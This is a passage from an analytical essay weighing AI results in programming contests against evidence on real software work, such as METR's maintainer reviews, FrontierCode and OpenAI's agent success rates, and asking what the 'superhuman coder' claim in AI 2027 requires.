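Ginsburg's experiments with an earlier version of NVIDIA's system are consistent with this explanation. On the 2025 olympiad problems, where the grader scores each subtask, five rounds of feedback raised the system's average score from 343.9 to 502.0. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the feedback is only right or wrong, the average number of problems solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving. The system also had less room to improve there, since it had solved three-quarters of the problems in the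 first round.

ICPC problems and AtCoder's algorithm finals also test different things. Psyho says the AtCoder problems require a lot of thought but relatively little code. An ICPC final gives each team five hours for 12 problems, an average of 25 minutes per problem. AtCoder's finalists had an average of 84 minutes per problem, and most of the problems were still solved by fewer than half of them. OpenAI's perfect ICPC score in September 2025 was therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI would have done in an AtCoder final at the time.

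Winning a heuristic contest shows that a system finds better approximate solutions than specialists do within a given time. It is little evidence of whether the system can find an exact algorithm that depends on one original observation, which the hardest Codeforces problems usually require. Only the algorithm final tested that ability against the best individuals.

### A Codeforces round attempted five days late

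Codeforces bars AI systems from solving problems in its rounds, so the nearest substitute for live competition is a test soon after a round ends. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase, describes one such test. The testers gave three AI systems two problems from a Division 1 round five days after it was held on 21 November 2026. The problems were newer than the systems' training data, and the systems had no internet access.

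In the round itself, 519 people had two hours to solve seven problems. Kevin114514, rated 3659, won and was the only one to solve problem E2, which is about a game in which two players use their pieces to knock out each other's pieces. Ten others submitted programs for E2 and failed, including potato167 and Radewoosh, who finished second and third overall. The table compares Kevin114514's times, counted from the start of the round, with the systems' times, counted from when each system received the problem.

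| Problem | People who solved it | Kevin114514 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 58 | 32 min 29 s | 6 min 51 s | 7 min 21 s | 9 min 4 s |
| E2 | 1 | 109 min 52 s | 12 min 31 s | No program | 15 min 32 s |

These times overstate how long Kevin114514 spent on D and E2. He submitted his third problem a little over 15 minutes into the round, so he spent about 17 minutes on D if he turned to it next. He solved an easier version of E2 in minute 70, which left only E2, and he needed another 39 minutes to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra was still about three times as fast on E2, even though it hadn't solved the easier version first.

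Claude's missing program reflects the test setup more than the model's ability. The testers had switched off its tools for that run. After about seven and a half minutes, it replied with a command to write and run a slow but reliable program to check its guess, but it couldn't carry out the command without tools.

The testers also judged the answers themselves instead of submitting them to Codeforces. For E2, they compared GPT's and Gemini's programs with a slow, reliable one on 10,000 small positions (at most four pieces per player) and found no errors. They had no known answers for large positions, so they checked only that the two programs agreed. Since both programs used the same rule, comparing the largest pieces first and then counting them, both could have been wrong in the same way. The hidden tests on Codeforces might still have rejected either program.

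The test shows that current models can probably solve a recent problem that only one of the strong humans who tried it solved. The test also didn't need the special hardware that NVIDIA used at the olympiad. But two problems aren't enough to tell where a system would have finished, because it might have failed one of the other five.

### How many contests include the strongest individuals?

The table lists the contests above by who took part and under what conditions.

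| Contest | Strongest individuals in the field? | How the AI took part | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | Yes | Exhibition match at the event | 2nd |
| IOI, 2025 | No, school students | In parallel, unsupervised | 6th |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | No, student teams | In parallel, with an official judge | Ahead of every team |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | Open to them | Official entrant | 1st |
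| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | Yes | Exhibition match at the event | 1st |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | Yes | Exhibition match at the event | 1st |
| IOI, 2026 | No, school students | In parallel, unsupervised | Ahead of every student |
| Codeforces round, November 2026 | Some of them | Later, on two problems | No rank |

In three contests, an AI system competed against a field of leading individuals at the same time and under the same published rules. All three were AtCoder finals, and OpenAI sponsored each one and supplied the AI. The conditions were comparable in time limits and submissions, but OpenAI has not disclosed its computing budget for any of the contests, so outsiders cannot compare the resources.

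Two of the three were heuristic contests, and OpenAI's system lost one of them. Only the third, an algorithm contest with five problems and 12 human opponents, put an AI in direct competition with the best individuals at the kind of problem used for Codeforces ratings. The AI won, but one win alone sets only a very low lower bound on its chance of winning again. The size of the margin, along with weaker evidence such as the ICPC result and the November test, suggests that the win was not just luck.

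A second algorithm final with a different AI developer, a different sponsor and a published computing budget would add more evidence than another win over students. The next opportunity at AtCoder is probably in 2027. By then the organisers may struggle to find problems that the best humans can solve in seven hours but the best AI systems can't.

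## Does winning contests show superhuman coding ability in general?

OpenAI's system had seven hours to write five short programs when it won AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final. Few professional programmers spend their days on such tasks, so the win is evidence about other programming work only if the same ability carries over to it.

### What contests sample

A contest problem specifies exactly what the program must do, and a solution succeeds if it passes automatic tests. Contestants write a new program, rarely more than a few hundred lines long, that nobody needs to extend or keep running after the contest.

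Contest problems differ from, say, fixing an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice. The programmer must first work out when this happens, perhaps by talking to the staff who handle complaints. The cause may lie in code that a dozen people wrote over ten years. A quick patch might break refunds, while a redesign could take months, and someone has to choose between them. The fix may be only five lines long, but colleagues must be able to understand it next year, and unlike in a contest, no hidden tests can confirm that the complaints will stop.

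Contest programming still overlaps with programming on the job. Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, writes in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (ruberik, 2017) that regular contestants get a lot of practice at simple things they will do constantly in a job, and at harder things they will need occasionally.

### Broad ability or special training?

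One view is that contest skill reflects general reasoning. A good problem is new to everyone, so a contestant has to find its structure, invent a method, check that the method is right and turn it into working code. Those steps recur throughout technical work. OpenAI's sixth place at the 2025 olympiad fits this view, because the company used general-purpose models it had not trained for the event. Contest winners can also go on to succeed in other technical work. Jakub Pachocki won Code Jam in 2012 and is now OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, though one example can't show how contest winners usually fare.

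The opposing view is that contests measure a narrow skill that responds unusually well to training. Because every problem comes with automatic tests, a developer can have a model attempt problems millions of times and reward each correct program without anyone judging the results. No automatic test can check within seconds whether a design will still suit its users in two years. Systems can also use methods that work only where programs are quick to check, as o3 did when it chose its submissions from 1,162 programs. In LiveCodeBench Pro, the models' ratings varied more between types of problem than people's did, which suggests that models are less consistent than people even within contests.

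Suppose a developer trains a model only on contest problems and its contest rating rises by 300 points. The model should also get better at repairing an unfamiliar codebase if contest skill is mostly general reasoning, but not if the skill is narrow.

### Contest winners at Google

The best-known evidence about people is a remark by Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. In a lecture called "How Computers Learn", he said that Google had applied machine learning to hiring and found that winning programming contests was a negative factor for job performance. According to the programming blog catonmat, his explanation was that contest winners are used to producing solutions fast, while people do better at work if they are reflective and make sure things are right.

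The study behind the remark had serious flaws, according to ruberik. In the mid-2000s, a team at Google built a model that scored each feature of an employee as a positive or negative predictor of performance. The model recorded only whether someone had taken part in contests, so the winner of the TopCoder Open counted the same as someone who had lost a weak regional round.

A single feature's score can also mislead when features overlap. ruberik once worked on a model that predicted clicks on advertisements. It lowered the predicted chance of a click when the user and the advertiser were both in Germany, which seems absurd. One possible explanation was that another feature, a German user seeing an advertisement with a German word in it, had already raised the chance by more. Similarly, a negative score for contests might only have offset a positive score for something contestants tend to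 have in common.

Norvig later corrected the claim on the discussion site Hacker News. The correlation appeared in the first, small data set but disappeared when the team gathered more data. He concluded that when someone collects data on many rare events, some of them will "display a spurious correlation". If a team tests 100 features unrelated to performance, about five will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

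### How hiring can create a negative correlation

Even a correlation that held up in more data would be weak evidence about applicants, because hiring can create one. *Berkson's paradox* (Zliobaite, 2015) illustrates Norvig's remark with a university that gives each candidate a contest score and a job score, both from 0 to 100, and admits those whose scores add up to 150 or more. An employer could select people the same way, using interviews to estimate the job score.

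Suppose the two scores are unrelated among applicants and every combination is equally likely. One applicant in eight gets in, and the rule has this effect:

| Contest score | Average job score of all applicants | Job score needed | Average job score of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 90 | 95 |
| 80 | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 75 |

Someone who did only moderately well in contests must be excellent at the job to be hired, while a champion can be hired with average job skills. The two scores are uncorrelated among applicants but have a correlation of −0.5 among the people hired.

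Selection can even reverse a useful signal. If the scores follow bell curves and correlate at +0.5 among applicants, hiring the top eighth by combined score leaves a correlation of about −0.3 among employees. The employer would be right to consider contest results when hiring, even though they would look like a bad sign in its staff records.

Google's hiring may have worked somewhat like this. ruberik thinks the company gave contests too much weight in the early 2000s. With a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam, ruberik was hired as an intern after one phone interview. The blog compares this kind of hiring to a basketball team that lets scouts pick half its players and picks the rest from a list of the country's highest jumpers. The high jumpers would be the worst players on the team, even though jumping helps in basketball.

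Norvig described another case of this kind in *Coders at Work*, quoted in *Interviewing* (2010). Among the people Google had hired, getting the lowest possible score from one interviewer was one of the best predictors of success. Anyone hired despite such a score must have impressed somebody else a great deal, so the correlation doesn't mean that low scores make people good at their jobs.

In *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good*, erikbern (2015) points out that contest skill must correlate positively with skill at programming work in the population as a whole, since most people can't program at all. But that doesn't help an employer much in choosing between two experienced programmers.

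A positive correlation also gets less informative at the extremes. *Why the tails come apart* explains that when two traits are correlated, the person with the highest score on one usually doesn't have the highest score on the other. Among 10,000 programmers whose contest skill and software skill follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the best contestant's expected scores are nearly four standard deviations above the mean at contests but less than two above it at software work. Roughly 300 of the others would exceed that software score. Even with a correlation of 0.9, about three would exceed the best contestant's expected software score. Being the world's best at contests is therefore weak evidence of being the world's best at software.

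These human correlations may not apply to AI at all. A person who is very good at contests has usually also studied, worked with others and used other people's software. But a developer can train a model on millions of contest problems without giving it any comparable experience of maintaining a program.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

For AI systems, studies of real software provide more direct evidence. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark, contains 500 past issues from 12 open-source projects. Unlike contest problems, these issues require changes to an existing codebase, but as in contests, automatic tests check whether a model's change resolves each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines human reviews of the same changes.

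METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, but this time accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with half its changes accepted would score about 74%.

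Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. The jobs were mostly small, with the original human solutions changing about 17 lines on average.

GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, but in METR's study its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. This weakness would not have affected its ICPC result, because style doesn't count there.

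METR doesn't regard its result as a fundamental limit on AI. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. A later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities that are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

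A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, grades code partly by maintainers' standards. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, solutions are graded with hidden tests and the maintainers' criteria, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

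Hyrax (2026) lists scores on FrontierCode's Diamond tasks from June 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. DeepSeek had given Gemini 3.1 Pro a Codeforces rating of 3052, which is legendary grandmaster level. This is a good reason not to treat a contest rating as a measure of software skill. The low score doesn't show that the model is worse than a typical programmer, who might also fail most of these tasks when new to the project. Developers have since released much stronger models, whose scores may be far higher.

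Some evidence from everyday use is more favourable. Tandemly, a site that summarises software research, reports that open-source projects accept AI agents' changes at least as often as people's, but that programmers rewrite the agents' code more afterwards. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because in everyday use people choose which jobs to give an agent and may correct its work before submitting it. Neither contest results nor acceptance rates can measure the extra work of rewriting code later.

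A fuller test would take many models released at about the same time and compare their contest ratings with how often maintainers accept their code. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so comparing models from several years would show a strong correlation even if contest training did not improve their software work.

### AI agents at work inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. From 1 August to 18 October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. The table groups the estimates by how long a person would need for the task.

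| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks in the table are often longer than a contest problem, but length can't be the only difficulty, because OpenAI's contest system solved problems that none of the 12 AtCoder finalists could solve in seven hours. Code for serving models also has to fit into a large existing system, and much of its quality becomes apparent only when the system runs.

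The two results aren't a controlled comparison. OpenAI's contest system could use an undisclosed amount of extra computing power. A task that an agent failed to finish alone might have needed only a brief hint. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the improvement since March could partly reflect better choices. The 25% figure also lacks a human baseline, and an engineer working without help would fail some of these tasks too.

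Staff researchers interviewed for the report complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But they also credited OpenAI's agent Codex with helping produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research a great deal. METR found in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that this implies about a tenfold increase in individual researchers' effective labour. Progress depends partly on computing power for training, which AI assistance doesn't increase, so better methods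 must arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

That figure depends on several rough assumptions, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. METR's measurement also comes from clearly defined tasks, so it has some of the same bias as a contest. Still, an effect this large would be hard to explain if AI systems were good only at contest problems. AI systems could produce this effect without being better engineers than the best humans, because a company can run thousands of agents at once and discard their failures.

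### The "superhuman coder" of AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, a forecast published in April 2025, uses a much more demanding standard than any contest. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define a superhuman coder as an AI system that a company could use to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with only 5% of its computing power. On average, each agent must complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in every researcher's area of expertise.

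A company with 100 research engineers would therefore run 3,000 agents, each finishing a 40-hour job in 80 minutes. In the November 2026 test on Codeforces problems, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest problem in twelve and a half minutes, about three times as fast as the only human who solved it during the round. To be 30 times as fast, it would have needed to finish in under 80 seconds.

Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to master a benchmark of research tasks well before it met this definition, and they listed the abilities it would still lack. The right-hand column combines their milestones.

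| | Algorithm contest | On the way to a superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task | Minutes to hours | About a month for a human |
| Amount of code | One new program | Changes to over 20,000 lines, in files totalling over 500,000 |
| Instructions | Complete and exact | A vague, high-level description |
| Checking | Automatic tests | No tests provided |
| Scope | One problem at a time | Several codebases that must work together |

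Forecasters disagreed about how long AI would take to gain these abilities. At the 2024 pace of progress, the median estimates for learning to work without tests or detailed instructions were 3 months from Jurkovic, 6 from Lifland, and 18 from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Contest results can't settle this disagreement because contests always supply tests and instructions.

FutureSearch's critique, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, adds that real software work requires setting priorities and communicating with colleagues. Even when asked only to make one routine run faster, a team of agents must decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results. The definition leaves out a large part of research, deciding what to investigate. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that such open-ended work is still hard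 for the leading agents, though it calls the findings tentative.

The AI 2027 team has since adopted a somewhat weaker milestone. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), an "Automated Coder" exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Asked a similar question in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. This answer is hypothetical and concerns whole teams, so it can't show exactly how near the milestone is, but it measures AI's value to working researchers much more directly than a Codeforces rating does.

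### The claim that contests can support

Contest results are evidence for the narrower claim that the best AI systems can match or beat leading humans at inventing and programming algorithms for short, exactly specified problems with automatic tests. Some professional tasks fit that description. For example, a company replacing a slow route-planning routine could specify the inputs and outputs, measure the new version's speed and compare its answers with those of the old version. A system that wins algorithm contests is a good candidate for that job. Before trusting the system to redesign its delivery software, the company would need to see how it performs on similar projects.
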